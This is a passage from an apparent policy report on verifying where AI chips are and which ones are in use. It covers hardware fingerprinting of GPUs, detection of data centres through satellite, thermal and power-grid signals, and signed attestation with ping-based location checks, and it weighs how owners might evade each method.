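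Mittelsteadt cites research for the American defence agency DARPA in which a nearly identical method detected malicious software more than 99 per cent of the time. He concludes that such monitoring could detect violations "with certainty beyond a reasonable doubt". That goes too far, because a detection rate does not measure how often the monitor raises an alarm when nothing is wrong. If each of 10,000 monitors gave only one false alarm every three years, inspectors would have about nine to investigate every day.

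False alarms are likely because emissions change for innocent reasons. Mittelsteadt mentions ageing circuits and interference from power lines and radar jammers, and says engineers would have to measure and allow for these effects. Emissions also change with the software a chip runs. Inspectors could record a drone's limited set of programs in advance, but a cloud company's accelerators run whatever its customers send. A monitor in a data centre would therefore have to ignore changes in software and respond only to the hardware, perhaps by tracking the exact rate of each clock.

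Owners might also object to the sensor. Mittelsteadt sees protecting their secrets as an advantage of his proposal, because the monitor never reads the machine's code and the emissions are too garbled to reveal it. But Horvath and colleagues later recovered some of the numbers that make up a neural network by placing a probe directly over a small Nvidia processor. They say extracting a whole model is still very difficult, but a company that had spent hundreds of millions of dollars training one might not want a foreign inspector's antenna a few centimetres from its chips. A monitor that reported only whether the hardware had changed would reveal less, provided the owner could check that it reported nothing else.

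## How individual chips differ and how the difference is read

An inspector who can run a program on a chip can tell it from others of its model without an antenna. The program can time the chip's own operations, and the times differ slightly from one chip to the next. A *hardware fingerprint* is a pattern of measured behaviour, caused by manufacturing differences, that distinguishes one chip from others of the same model.

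### Why two chips of the same model differ

A chip factory copies one design onto every die, but the copies are not exact. The thinnest parts of a modern transistor are only a few dozen atoms across, so a few atoms more or less affect how fast the transistor switches. Some wires also come out thinner than others. Manufacturers set the clock slow enough for the slowest circuits to keep up, so all working chips of a model compute the same results. But signals still travel a little faster on some chips than on others.

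Chips of the same model can also differ in which of their parts are disabled. An Nvidia GPU consists largely of streaming multiprocessors (SMs), processing units that work in parallel. A large die often has a defect, so Nvidia includes more SMs in the design than the product needs and disables a few. The L40, a data-centre GPU, uses 142 of the 144 SMs in its design, and the two disabled SMs can be in different places on different chips.

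The pattern of disabled SMs alone could not identify an L40. There are 144 × 143 / 2 = 10,296 ways to disable two of 144 SMs, so in a batch of 100,000 chips about ten would share each pattern on average. Chips with the same pattern have to be told apart by small differences in speed.

A factory can't copy a particular chip, because it can't control the variations that make each chip different. Engineers use these variations in a *physically unclonable function* (PUF), which takes an input, called the challenge, and produces a response that depends on the chip's physical details. In an arbiter PUF, two electrical pulses start together along paths of the same design, and a circuit at the end records which arrives first. The challenge sets switches that determine each pulse's route. With 64 switches there are 2⁶⁴ possible challenges, far too many to record every response.

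As with radio emissions, a response can identify a chip only if someone has a trusted earlier measurement of it. Making and keeping that record is called *enrolment*. Later, an inspector sends one of the recorded challenges and compares the new response with the old one. The two rarely match exactly because the measurements are noisy, so the inspector has to decide how large a difference to accept. Accepting larger differences makes it less likely that noise will cause the right chip to be rejected, but more likely that another chip will pass.

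### Fingerprints from web pages

An arbiter PUF is an extra circuit that designers must add to the chip, but GPU fingerprinting gets similar behaviour from circuits already there. It began as a way to track people on the web. *DRAWNAPART* (Laor, Mehanna et al., 2022) tested whether a website could tell apart computers with identical hardware and software. A web page gave the GPU a set of small drawing tasks and made one of them slow, so that the total time depended mainly on which processing unit received the slow task. The page repeated this with different tasks slowed down, and the resulting list of times served as the fingerprint.

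On ten identical computers with Nvidia GTX 1650 cards, the best version of the method identified the right computer 95.8 per cent of the time, compared with 10 per cent for guessing. Accuracy was lower on other hardware, with a best result of 63.7 per cent on 23 identical Intel machines.

To check that the fingerprint came from the chip, Laor and colleagues swapped the hard drives of two computers, and each fingerprint stayed with its computer. When they swapped the processors, which contained the graphics units, the fingerprints moved with them. The physical cause is less clear. Experts they consulted suggested differences in power consumption or in the response to heat, but testing either idea would require design details that only manufacturers have.

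Later methods make threads (separate strands of a program) race each other instead of timing the chip's work. In *LockedApart*, Laor and Oren made threads compete for a lock that only one can hold at a time, and used the order in which they got it as the fingerprint. On six identical GTX 1650 machines, this was 16 times faster than the drawing method and more accurate. In *Unveiling Privacy Risks in WebGPU through Hardware-based Device Fingerprinting*, Hohentanner, Kemmerzell and Florschütz (2025) used a shared counter in a method they call AtomicIncrement.

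### The race on 24 H200s

The experiment most relevant to AI agreements uses a refined version of this counter race. In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel (2026) want to replace the secret keys that chips now use to identify themselves in location checks, because someone with physical access to a chip might extract its key.

The test begins when a server sends the chip a number called the seed. The program on the chip uses the seed to generate random-looking numbers, which select one thread in each SM and a short delay for that thread. After its delay, the thread reads a shared counter and adds one to it. The hardware handles these requests one at a time, so every thread gets a different number that shows its place in the order. The program repeats this for many rounds, with new threads and delays each time, and regularly makes all the SMs wait for one another.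 The numbers read from the counter across all rounds form the fingerprint.

Tee and Happel measure the distance between two fingerprints by adding up the absolute differences between corresponding numbers. If a race had only three SMs, and they finished in places 0, 1 and 2 on one chip and 1, 0 and 2 on another, the distance would be 1 + 1 + 0 = 2. Two runs on the same chip should usually be closer together than runs on different chips.

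Changing the seed changes the challenge, so an owner cannot cheat by saving the first response, moving the chip and sending the saved response every time. Tee and Happel ran 16 seeds on eight chips and found that different seeds gave clearly different fingerprints.

The main test used 24 H200s rented from a cloud marketplace. Each chip ran two seeds ten times each, for a total of 480 runs of about 2.9 seconds. For each chip and seed, eight runs served as the enrolment record and the other two as later checks. Each check was then compared with the enrolled fingerprints to see whether the closest one came from the same chip.

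With a single run, Tee and Happel identified the right chip 98.8 per cent of the time, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 97.3 to 99.5 per cent. The errors came from occasional runs that differed a lot from others on the same chip. They therefore used two runs and kept the closer match. This raised the accuracy to 100 per cent, with an interval of 98.5 to 100 per cent.

These intervals are about what a standard formula gives for 480 independent trials and 240 independent pairs. But there were only 24 chips, and ten runs on one chip are repeated measurements of the same object. The intervals therefore show how reliably the method recognises these 24 chips, but are much weaker evidence of how often it would confuse two chips from a larger group.

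The test also always included the right chip among the candidates. Picking the closest match works in that case, but if an owner substituted a chip that nobody had enrolled, the method would still match it to one of the 24. A real check needs a threshold for rejecting a chip, and allowing two attempts would give a substitute a second chance to pass.

### Maps of memory delays

Another way to fingerprint a GPU is to measure how long each SM takes to fetch data. Alpay and Başaran (2026), in *Non-Uniform L2 Cache Latency Across the Streaming Multiprocessors of an NVIDIA L40*, timed fetches from the level-2 cache, fast memory on the die that all the SMs share. The delay ranged from 222 to 339 clock cycles, depending on the SM and the part of the cache, although programmers usually treat it as a single number, about 279 cycles on the L40. Repeated measurements typically varied by less than a hundredth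 of a cycle.

Much of this pattern comes from the chip's layout, which puts some SMs further from the cache than others, so every L40 should have a similar pattern. To see how individual chips differ, Alpay and Başaran measured a second L40. The average delays were almost the same, at 277.5 and 277.8 cycles, but the maps of delay by SM had a correlation of only 0.63, which means that one map accounts for about 40 per cent of the variation in the other. A classifier told the two chips apart every time. Alpay and Başaran think the most likely cause is a combination of manufacturing variation and differences in which SMs are disabled.

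Two chips are enough to show that L40s can differ, but not how often two would look alike. The two chips were also in different host computers with different versions of Nvidia's driver software. If the drivers numbered the SMs differently, that alone would make the maps look different. Swapping the cards between the computers, as Laor and colleagues did with processors, would have been a good check.

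Alpay and Alpay (2026), in *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation*, used a similar map to help cloud customers check that they are still renting the same GPU. They report that it distinguished between two chips with 100 per cent accuracy, but the chips were different models. One was an RTX 5090 with 170 SMs and the other an RTX PRO 6000 with 188, so counting the SMs would have been enough to tell them apart. They adjusted the data so that the classifier could use only the shape of the delays, but the test still compared two different models. They acknowledge this and rely on earlier work for the claim that chips of the same model differ.

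Their measurements are better evidence of a chip's model. On an H200, the SMs form two groups of 66, and fetching data from the other group's side takes 31 extra cycles. A B200, which joins two dies in one package, has two groups of 74 and an extra delay of 30 cycles. The older V100 has no such division, so an owner who claimed that a V100 was an H200 would have trouble reproducing the H200's pattern of delays.

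Rounding errors can also identify a GPU's model. A computer keeps only a limited number of digits, so the order in which it adds numbers can change the total. For example, suppose it keeps three digits and has to add 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it adds from left to right, 100.4 rounds to 100, and adding 0.4 again still gives 100. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and 100.8 rounds to 101. Different GPU models perform long sums in different orders, which leaves a characteristic pattern of small errors.

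Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026), in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, propose using the pattern of rounding errors in a result to check that an approved model of GPU did the calculation. They note that this pattern can't distinguish individual GPUs. Chips of the same model running the same software do the sums in the same order, so they make the same rounding errors. Small differences in transistor speed affect how long the calculation takes, but not the result.

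### From 24 chips to a registry of a million

An international registry might hold a million chips or more, so even a rare resemblance between two chips would matter. The 24 H200s form 24 × 23 / 2 = 276 different pairs, and with the better of two runs Tee and Happel never mistook one chip for another. Suppose that any two chips have a probability *p* of matching by accident, and that the pairs are independent. The chance of seeing no false match in 276 pairs is then

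(1 − *p*)²⁷⁶

This falls to 5 per cent when *p* is about 1.1 per cent. The experiment is therefore fairly good evidence against a false-match rate much above 1 per cent, but it can't rule out a rate of 1 per cent. At that rate, a chip compared with a registry of a million chips would falsely match about 10,000 of them.

The true rate may be far lower than 1 per cent, which is only the lowest limit that so few chips can establish. The pairs are not independent, since each chip appears in 23 of them, so the limit should be a little higher. Lowering the limit to one in a million would take about 3 million pairs without a false match. It would take 2,450 chips to provide that many pairs, and a single large data centre has many more than that.

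Results from larger groups are a reason for some caution. Hohentanner and colleagues re-identified a device from a pool of 500 with 70 per cent accuracy. When Laor and colleagues tried their method on roughly 2,000 volunteers' computers, with ten enrolment sessions for each, the closest match was right only 9 per cent of the time. Both figures are far better than guessing but much worse than the best laboratory results. Both methods had to run in a web browser on people's own devices, so the H200 method might stay more accurate in large groups.

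Checking a claimed identity is much easier than searching a registry. If an owner says that a chip is number 417,203, the inspector compares it with only that record. At a false-match rate of 1 per cent, a substitute would have one chance in a hundred of passing, and an owner who had replaced dozens of chips would almost certainly be caught. *CPU-Auth* (Swift, 2024), which fingerprints ordinary processors, begins with this kind of check because it needs only a yes-or-no answer. Even so, test data can be scarce. Swift collected more than 50,000 recordings from visitors to a website, but only 225 devices supplied the two or more needed to compare a device with itself.

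Some tasks do require a search. If customs officers seize a chip with a false label, they have no claimed identity to check. Sales records might narrow the possibilities to a thousand chips, which would still leave about ten false matches at a rate of 1 per cent. An inspector who suspects that an owner has shown her the same thousand chips at two sites has to compare every chip at one site with every chip at the other. That takes a million comparisons and could produce 10,000 false matches at the same rate. More challenges would help, as Tee and Happel suggest. If three challenges each had an independent 1 per cent false-match rate, the combined rate would be one in a million. But two chips that resemble each other on one challenge may well do so on the next, so the improvement is likely to be smaller.

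### Restarts, heat and age

A fingerprint also has to stay the same for as long as the registry needs it. Laor and colleagues found that restarting a computer could change its fingerprint. After a restart, accuracy on one group of ten computers fell to 50.3 per cent, from a best result of 93 per cent. Some computers kept their fingerprints, while others had a different one after every restart. A browser update also reduced accuracy, from about 90 to 60 per cent, although training on data from several browser versions restored it.

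AtomicIncrement seems more robust. Hohentanner and colleagues analysed more than 2 million fingerprints and report that accuracy stayed stable under various device conditions. This is encouraging for the H200 method, which developed from AtomicIncrement, but Tee and Happel have not yet shown that their fingerprints survive transport, power cycles and temperature changes.

Laor and colleagues saw no effect from temperature, but they tested only between 26.4 and 37 °C. Alpay and Başaran ran an L40 at full load for an hour, at 63 °C, and each SM's average delay drifted by at most 0.08 cycles. Alpay and Alpay found similar stability over six hours on the RTX 5090. The finer details were less stable. Software that had learned to recognise each SM on an idle L40 was right only 8.5 per cent of the time when the chip was busy, but 91.4 per cent of the time after retraining under load. An inspector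 should therefore test a chip in the same state as when it was enrolled.

Ageing is harder to test because it takes years. If all the transistors slowed equally, the order of a race would hardly change, but the hottest and busiest parts of a chip are likely to age faster. Tee and Happel suggest either modelling such changes and correcting for them or recording fingerprints under a range of conditions. The second approach could deal with temperature, but nobody can record in advance how a chip will behave after four years in a data centre. Inspectors could instead update the record at each visit, since the chip should change little in a few months.

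### Imitating a chip

An owner might try to produce the right response without the chip, for example by stealing the registry, which lists the challenges with their responses. Using each seed only once stops the owner from reusing old responses but makes enrolment longer. Eight runs for each seed take about 23 seconds, so a new challenge every week for five years would need 260 seeds and about 1 hour 40 minutes on every chip before sale.

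A more ambitious owner could study the chip and write a program that simulates it. People have done this to simple arbiter PUFs by training software on recorded responses until it could predict new ones. No one has published such an attack on the H200 race, but the L40 results suggest that the timing of a GPU may be fairly predictable. A formula that adds one number for the SM and one for the part of the cache explains 87 per cent of the variation in delay, and one further term raises this to 98 per cent. An owner with the chip could measure these numbers. The race is more complicated than these delays because the SMs interfere with one another. The simulation would also have to finish in time.

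Tee and Happel acknowledge that they have not shown their method to be secure. They call for repeated attempts to break it, preferably with help from people who know the chip's internal design. They also propose developing many different fingerprinting programs, so that an owner who had learned to imitate the known ones would risk being caught by a new one. Inspectors would have to write these extra programs in advance, run them on every chip during enrolment and keep them secret for years, because they would have no earlier responses to compare for a program written after the sale.

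### What it takes to read a fingerprint

The differences between chips are intrinsic, but an inspector can read them only if the chip has power and a working computer around it, the inspector has a way to run a program on it, and someone enrolled it earlier. The holder also has to cooperate. Alpay and Alpay acknowledge that whoever controls the machine can cut the power or refuse to run the test.

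A refusal to answer the challenge is at least a reason to investigate a declared chip, but if the chip is hidden, there is nobody to send the challenge to. A fingerprint also would not have helped the agents in New Jersey while the relabelled boards were in their boxes. The agents would have had to install the boards in a suitable server and run the test, and they could have identified the individual chips only if someone had recorded their fingerprints before the sale.

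Chips already in use have the same problem. An inspector could enrol them on her first visit and check on later visits that they were still there, which would expose an owner who had since replaced them. But a record that begins in the owner's data centre can't show where a chip came from, so a smuggled H200 would enter the registry just as a legal one would.

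## What thousands of chips in one place reveal

The owner of a hidden cluster can refuse to run a fingerprinting program, but cannot run thousands of chips without a large supply of electricity. People who think AI chips are detectable can therefore point to the power lines, buildings and cooling equipment around them. The Scientific Advisory Board of the United Nations makes this argument in its brief on verification, which lists "Compute is detectable" as one of five reasons to base verification on computing power. The board says computing power is easier to monitor than data or algorithms because large-scale AI development takes a lot of physical equipment, often in big data centres.

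This claim is fairly cautious. It concerns large-scale development, not individual chips, and something much easier to monitor than an algorithm can still be hard to find. The board also acknowledges that developers could evade location-based checks by renting data centres in other countries.

### The heat from 10,000 chips

Nearly all the electrical energy that enters a data centre becomes heat, and very little leaves as signals in the network cables or stray radio waves. The owner therefore has to move heat out of the building as fast as the power lines bring energy in.

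Suppose a cluster has 10,000 of Nvidia's GB200 GPUs, which are newer than the H100. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (2026) describes a real cluster whose operators initially allowed 960 watts for each one, a limit they later found conservative. The rest of the server, the network and the storage also need power. To include these, Epoch AI's *Methodology* uses a factor of 1.74, which the research organisation took from the specifications of a GB200 rack. The computing equipment then needs

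10,000 × 960 × 1.74 = 16.7 million watts

or 16.7 megawatts (MW). Cooling and other losses raise the peak for the whole site by a further factor, which Epoch AI usually takes as 1.2 for companies such as Google and Amazon and 1.4 for others. The total is 20 to 23 MW. For H100s at their rated 700 watts, the same calculation gives about 15 to 17 MW.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* compares 1,000 MW to the demand of about a million American homes, so 20 MW would supply about 20,000. Removing 20 MW of heat would take evaporating about 8 litres of water a second, or 700 cubic metres a day. Using air that warms by 10 degrees instead would take about 1,700 cubic metres of air a second. Either method needs large fans, cooling towers or pipes.

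A cluster of this size is small by current standards. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) lists the largest known site, which Amazon runs for Anthropic in New Carlisle, with about 1,037 MW of computing equipment in November 2026, about 60 times the 16.7 MW in the example. xAI's Colossus 2 is second at 946 MW, and OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, is third at 824 MW. These figures are estimates of the power each site can draw, not its actual use. The record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI, so the biggest sites are becoming even harder to hide.

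### Data centres seen from above

Epoch AI looks for three features that together distinguish a modern AI data centre from a warehouse or factory. Cooling units with fans stand on the roof or around the building, backup generators stand in rows beside it, and a substation nearby connects it to the grid. Analysts can then estimate the site's power from the cooling units. A statistical model gives the capacity of each unit from features such as the number and width of its fans, and the power of the computing equipment is

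computing power = capacity per unit × number of units / overhead

where the overhead allows for heat from power supplies and lighting. At a Google site in Omaha, Nebraska, Epoch AI counted seven cooling towers with two 5.5-metre fans each, and the model gave a cooling capacity of 210.5 MW. A permit listed a water flow that works out at almost the same figure.

The agreement is not always this close. Epoch AI says its estimates of computing power are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80 per cent of the time, but it tuned the model partly on the same sites it used to check it. Misidentifying the cooling equipment can cause a much larger error. When Epoch AI mistook some air-cooled condensers in Wisconsin for cooling towers, the model gave 1,500 MW, which was unrealistic for a building of that size.

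The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* tested what images can add to companies' statements. The Emirati company Khazna announced a 100 MW data centre in Ajman in October 2024. On 21 April 2025 it reported that the steel structures were complete, but an image from 3 April shows that builders had not finished the foundations. The steel frame was only nearing completion around August. Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures", but its original plan to open by the third quarter of 2025 was clearly not realistic.

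The other case was xAI's first Colossus site, in Memphis, Tennessee. Images showed three substations. The local utility had said that one supplied 8 MW and that another would supply 150 MW. The third was about as big as the 150 MW one, which suggested that it would also supply 150 MW, and the utility later confirmed this. Epoch AI counted the cooling equipment and estimated 200 to 500 MW for the whole site, compared with a published figure of 300 MW.

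Aerial photographs from April 2025 also showed 35 gas turbines, though xAI had been offered permits for only 15 temporary ones. After public complaints, xAI began removing the extra turbines, and a satellite image from October showed 12.

In both cases the analysts already knew where to look. An image of the Ajman site from May 2024, before the announcement, shows only storage units and two fenced construction yards, which could have been for almost any kind of project. The Federation of American Scientists accepts that satellite images are poorly suited to finding data centres without other leads. Epoch AI also starts mainly from news, company announcements and databases. After reading that Amazon had data centres in Madison County, Mississippi, its researchers searched images of the county for cleared land and recognised the buildings because they resembled those at an Amazon site in Indiana.

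Epoch AI's *AI Data Centers* listed 75 sites in August 2026. Epoch AI estimates that the database covers 46 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90 per cent interval of 30 to 79 per cent. It concentrates on large sites that opened in 2024 or later, so the missing capacity isn't necessarily hidden. But a search that relies on announcements would be less likely to find a site whose owner made none.

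### Which chips, and how many

None of the visible equipment identifies the chips inside. Epoch AI sometimes learns the chip type from the owner, but usually infers it from which chips the company owns and when the site opened. For example, it assumes that a Microsoft data centre operating by the second quarter of 2025 uses Nvidia's B200.

The number of chips depends on this assumption. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* describes a site in Inner Mongolia with 170 MW for computing equipment. Epoch AI estimates that the site uses two models of Huawei's Ascend chip, with the combined performance of 81,000 H100s. The same power could supply about 140,000 actual H100s, at 700 watts each and with the 1.74 factor. A wrong guess about the chip would therefore change the estimate of computing capacity by a factor of about 1.7, even if the power figure were correct. Smuggled chips would be especially likely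 to cause this mistake, because their purchase would be missing from the data on chip ownership.

Analysts have their best chance to see inside a data center while it is being built. The Federation of American Scientists suggests that images taken before the roof goes on might show how many rows of racks the owner plans to install. This could improve an estimate of the site's capacity, but the images wouldn't show any chips because none would be installed yet.

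### Thermal images

A photograph can show cooling equipment without showing whether it is running. Infrared images might help. Scher and Thiergart suggest that a data centre could stay within a narrow temperature range all day, because its chips run constantly. SatVu, which sells thermal satellite images, advertises them in *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion* as a way to detect when a data centre starts operating.

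The thermal-imaging satellite HotSat-2, launched in March 2026, has a resolution of up to 3.5 metres, fine enough to distinguish individual buildings. The Federation of American Scientists expects useful signs of heat to be visible at that resolution, but leaves testing this to future research. Epoch AI sometimes uses thermal images from drones to check whether a known site is running.

Infrared cameras don't measure most of the heat that leaves a data centre. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, estimate that 10,000 H100s release about 10 MW and fit in a building of roughly 2,000 square metres. That is 5,000 watts per square metre, about five times strong midday sunlight. But a surface at absolute temperature *T* radiates at most σ*T*⁴ per square metre, where σ is the Stefan-Boltzmann constant. A roof at 40 °C with surroundings at 20 °C therefore loses a net of at most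 about 126 watts per square metre by radiation, or 0.25 MW in total. The other 97 per cent or so of the heat leaves mainly as warm air or water vapour.

A thermal camera can easily detect a difference of 20 degrees, so it could show that something in the building is producing heat. Working out how much heat would be much harder. Sunlight can heat an empty warehouse's roof to 40 °C, so night-time images are more useful.

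### Power swings on the grid

Training can produce a more distinctive signal in the electricity supply. Thousands of chips each work on part of a calculation, then pause to exchange results before continuing. *EasyRider* (2026) reports that an H100's power draw falls by about 80 per cent almost instantly during a pause. Since the chips pause together, the whole cluster's demand falls too.

*A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* (2026) calculates how large the swing in power demand could be. An H100 draws 700 watts at full power and about 100 when idle. With power supplies that are 90 per cent efficient, the grid supplies (700 − 100) / 0.9 = 667 watts less for each chip during a pause. If 100,000 chips pause at the same time, the drop is 66.7 MW.

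The swing is this large only because the chips are synchronised. It would be 6.7 MW for 10,000 synchronised chips, but if they paused at random times, most of the changes would cancel out and the total would typically vary by less than 0.1 MW.

The same paper cites measurements of power swings that repeat between once a second and once every few tens of seconds. *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads* (2025) mentions grid-monitoring reports that linked AI data centres to oscillations of about one cycle per second. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization* also describes large power swings when most of a cluster's GPUs work on a single training run.

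But there are few public measurements from whole sites. *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations* relied on modelling because data for the next generation of data centres was unavailable, and *Forced Oscillations in Power Systems Induced by Data Centers Hosting AI Workloads* (2026) modelled its load patterns for a similar reason. None of this work tested whether an observer could use the swings to find an unknown data centre.

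Demand from other heavy users of electricity also changes suddenly. *From Barrier to Bridge* (2026) argues that AI training is unlike any earlier industrial load, but also quotes a Texas grid-reliability official who compared AI data centres to steel mills, with their "very fast, very large ramps". Regular repetition of these changes might help to distinguish training from a steel furnace, but it would help less with a scientific supercomputer, whose processors can also wait for one another.

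Even owners with nothing to hide have reasons to remove the swings, because sudden changes can damage equipment and destabilise the grid. *EasyRider* describes a power supply for each rack that turns an abrupt drop into a gradual change over tens of seconds. The operators of the GB200 cluster tried smoothing demand with a small program that runs on the GPUs alongside the training. As owners adopt such methods, the grid signal will probably weaken.

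### Other sites that use as much power

A busy AI data centre uses a lot of electricity, at a fairly constant rate over hours and days, but so do many other places. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an American government count of 137 cryptocurrency mines with a combined capacity of 10,275 MW, an average of 75 MW each. The largest can draw up to 500 MW. Smelters, chip factories, paper mills, chemical plants and large hospitals also run day and night.

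An analyst can rule out many of these by what goes in and out. A smelter receives ore and ships metal, while a warehouse has lorries at its loading bays. Cryptocurrency mines are harder to distinguish because they also have racks of computers and a lot of cooling. They often have little backup power, since a power cut costs a miner only some income, whereas most data centres have rows of generators. But this difference is becoming less reliable. Epoch AI notes that the largest AI sites increasingly have much less backup capacity than their peak demand, and some mining companies have converted their sites to AI.

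Ordinary data centres are the hardest to tell apart from AI ones, because they also have substations, generators and cooling units. AI servers usually produce more heat for the same floor area, so a small building with a lot of cooling may be an AI data centre. But Scher and Thiergart think satellites are unlikely to distinguish the two. Amazon's standard data centres have no obvious cooling fans outside, yet one can hold tens of thousands of the company's Trainium AI chips. Epoch AI expects this design to become less practical as chips use more power.

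### Dispersed, idle and hidden chips

All these signs come from having so much equipment in one place, so they weaken when an owner spreads the chips out. If the 10,000 GB200s were divided equally among 100 buildings, each building would need about 0.2 MW. The buildings would give off the same total heat, but no instrument measures their combined output.

Koopmanschap and Barten describe how the visible equipment changes with the size of the site. A site with 10,000 H100s would probably have large cooling towers or chillers, which are unusual on a small building. A site with 1,000 could use the sort of chillers found at hospitals and hotels. A hundred would fit in a 12-metre container cooled by ordinary air-conditioning units, which 43 per cent of American commercial buildings also have.

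Koopmanschap and Barten also cite a test in which software searched satellite images for data centres. The software recognised every data centre above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four smaller ones. They warn that this single test does not establish the smallest size anyone could detect. More effort might find smaller sites, and intelligence agencies may have better methods. The test also did not involve owners who were trying to hide their data centres.

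Switching the chips off removes the heat and the power swings. In a cluster of 10,000 H100s, even idling the chips would cut their own power demand from 7 MW to about 1 MW. But the substation and cooling towers would remain, so an observer might think the building was full of working chips after the owner had moved them elsewhere.

An owner could also put the chips at a site that already uses a lot of power. At a smelter that draws 500 MW, another 20 MW would increase demand by only 4 per cent. Cooling the chips with river water could make the heat harder to notice, because 20 MW would warm a river flowing at 100 cubic metres a second by just 0.05 degrees. An owner who generated electricity on site could keep the demand out of the utility's records, but would need fuel, and the turbines might be visible, as xAI's were in Memphis.

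Putting the chips underground would hide the building but not remove the need for power and cooling. Sensors might pick up vibrations from the fans and compressors, but Koopmanschap and Barten note that the sensors have to be near the suspected site. This makes them more useful for confirming a suspicion than for searching a country. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) similarly treats satellite images as a less robust supplement to other methods, such as whistleblower programmes and staff interviews.

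## How identity and location are built into chips

Satellite images and power readings don't show which chips a data centre contains, but a chipmaker can partly solve this problem by designing a signature into the chip. The most developed of these signatures are digital. They let a distant computer verify which individual chip it is communicating with and calculate the maximum distance to that chip.

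### A key and a signed reply

Every mobile phone has an identification number that it sends to the network when it connects. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, notes that networks check this number against a list of stolen phones and block any phone on it. But anyone who learns a phone's number can program it into another phone. An AI chip can give better proof of its identity by showing that it holds a secret number without revealing the number.

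The manufacturer puts this secret number, the private key, into the chip's circuits at the factory. A matching public key can be given to anyone. The manufacturer also uses a private key of its own to sign a certificate, which is a statement that this public key belongs to a particular chip of a particular model.

To check the chip, a verifier sends it a challenge, a random number that nobody has used before. The chip uses its private key to calculate a signature from the challenge and sends back the signature and the certificate. The verifier tests the signature with the chip's public key and the certificate with the manufacturer's public key.

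A toy version of one signature scheme, RSA, shows how this is possible. Suppose the private key is 7, the public key is the pair 3 and 33, and the challenge is 4. The chip raises 4 to the power of 7, which gives 16,384, and divides by 33. The remainder, 16, is the signature. The verifier raises 16 to the power of 3, which gives 4,096, and divides that by 33. The remainder is 4, the original challenge, so the signature is valid.

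With numbers this small, anyone could work out the private key, because 33 is 3 × 11. Real keys are so large that no one knows how to do the equivalent calculation in a reasonable time. Many systems also use a different kind of arithmetic.

As with fingerprints, the challenge has to be new each time so that the owner can't replay an old reply.

In attestation, the chip also signs measurements of its own configuration. Nvidia says that on its recent GPUs, software on the server collects the measurements and the chip's key signs them. A remote Nvidia service then compares them with reference values that the company created along with the chip's firmware (its built-in software), and returns a pass or a fail. Aarne (2025) writes in *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property* that this already allows a device to prove to outsiders that it is a real Nvidia chip with the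 latest security updates. He describes the existing methods as a patchwork, and says governments can't make agreements about them until someone writes precise standards.

Putting keys in chips need not be expensive. In Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips*, Erik Wood of the German chipmaker Infineon recalls studying in 2020 how to build location tracking into chips, with the final programming done in secure rooms. This would have turned a $2 chip into a $5 one. Infineon instead adds a key at its own factory, which lets a customer confirm later where the chip came from. Even the extra $3 would add little to the price of an accelerator that sells for tens of thousands of dollars.

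A valid digital signature identifies both the type of chip and the individual chip, which an X-ray or a radio antenna can't reliably do. It shows that the chip is somewhere with power and a network connection, but not whether that is Beijing or New Jersey.

### What a reply time proves

The time a reply takes can show where the chip might be. In *ping-based location verification*, a trusted server at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a challenge and times the signed reply.

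Suppose the chip is at a distance *d*, signals travel at a speed *v*, and the chip takes a time *p* to produce its reply. The round trip takes

*t* = 2*d* / *v* + *p*

The landmark doesn't know *p*, but *p* can't be less than zero, so

*d* ≤ *vt* / 2

Light in optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres per millisecond, two-thirds of its speed in a vacuum. If a message and its reply take 10 milliseconds over fibre, the chip is at most 200 × 10 / 2 = 1,000 kilometres away. Radio and satellite links can be faster than fibre, but nothing is faster than light in a vacuum, which covers about 300 kilometres per millisecond. At that speed the limit is 1,500 kilometres, and no equipment can return a reply from farther away in the same time.

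If the landmark is in Singapore, a reply within 10 milliseconds rules out mainland China, which is over 2,000 kilometres away. Nearby countries are harder to tell apart. IAPS gives the example of a Russian company that runs a chip in Kaliningrad and claims it is in Gdańsk, about 100 kilometres away in Poland. To rule out Kaliningrad even if signals travelled at the speed of light in a vacuum, a landmark in Gdańsk would need a reply within 0.67 milliseconds.

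The stricter limit can also reject chips whose owners report their location truthfully. Suppose the check requires a chip to be within 1,000 kilometres of a landmark. At the speed of light in a vacuum, the reply must arrive within 6.7 milliseconds. A chip 900 kilometres away on a fibre connection needs at least 9 milliseconds, so it would fail despite being within range. After some experiments with real reply times, IAPS thinks such failures could happen in more than half of cases.

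Internet messages can also take indirect routes. IAPS describes a message from Moscow to New York that went through St Petersburg, Stockholm, Munich, Stockholm again and Helsinki, and covered 11,050 kilometres instead of about 7,500. Some methods correct for this by learning how long messages normally take in each region, and their typical error can be less than 10 kilometres when there are many landmarks nearby. But an owner with a private fibre line can send messages faster than these methods assume, so only the speed of light gives a firm limit on the distance.

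Any problem on the route delays the reply. An owner can add delay on purpose to make the chip look farther away, but can't make it look nearer, because the chip would have to reply before the challenge arrived. This is another reason to make the challenge random. If the owner could predict it, the chip could reply early and look nearer than it was.

A fast reply therefore shows that a chip is near a landmark, but a slow one doesn't prove that it is far away. For example, a 100-millisecond reply to a Singapore landmark doesn't prove that the chip has left Singapore. To show that a chip is not in a forbidden country, its owner has to show that it is close to a landmark somewhere else. Slowing the replies to every landmark would leave a huge area of possible locations, and AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025) points out that this could itself make regulators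 suspicious.

### Why timing depends on identity

A reply time by itself locates only the device that sent the reply. If landmarks accepted unsigned replies, an owner could leave a cheap computer in Singapore to answer the landmarks and move the accelerators to Shenzhen, China.

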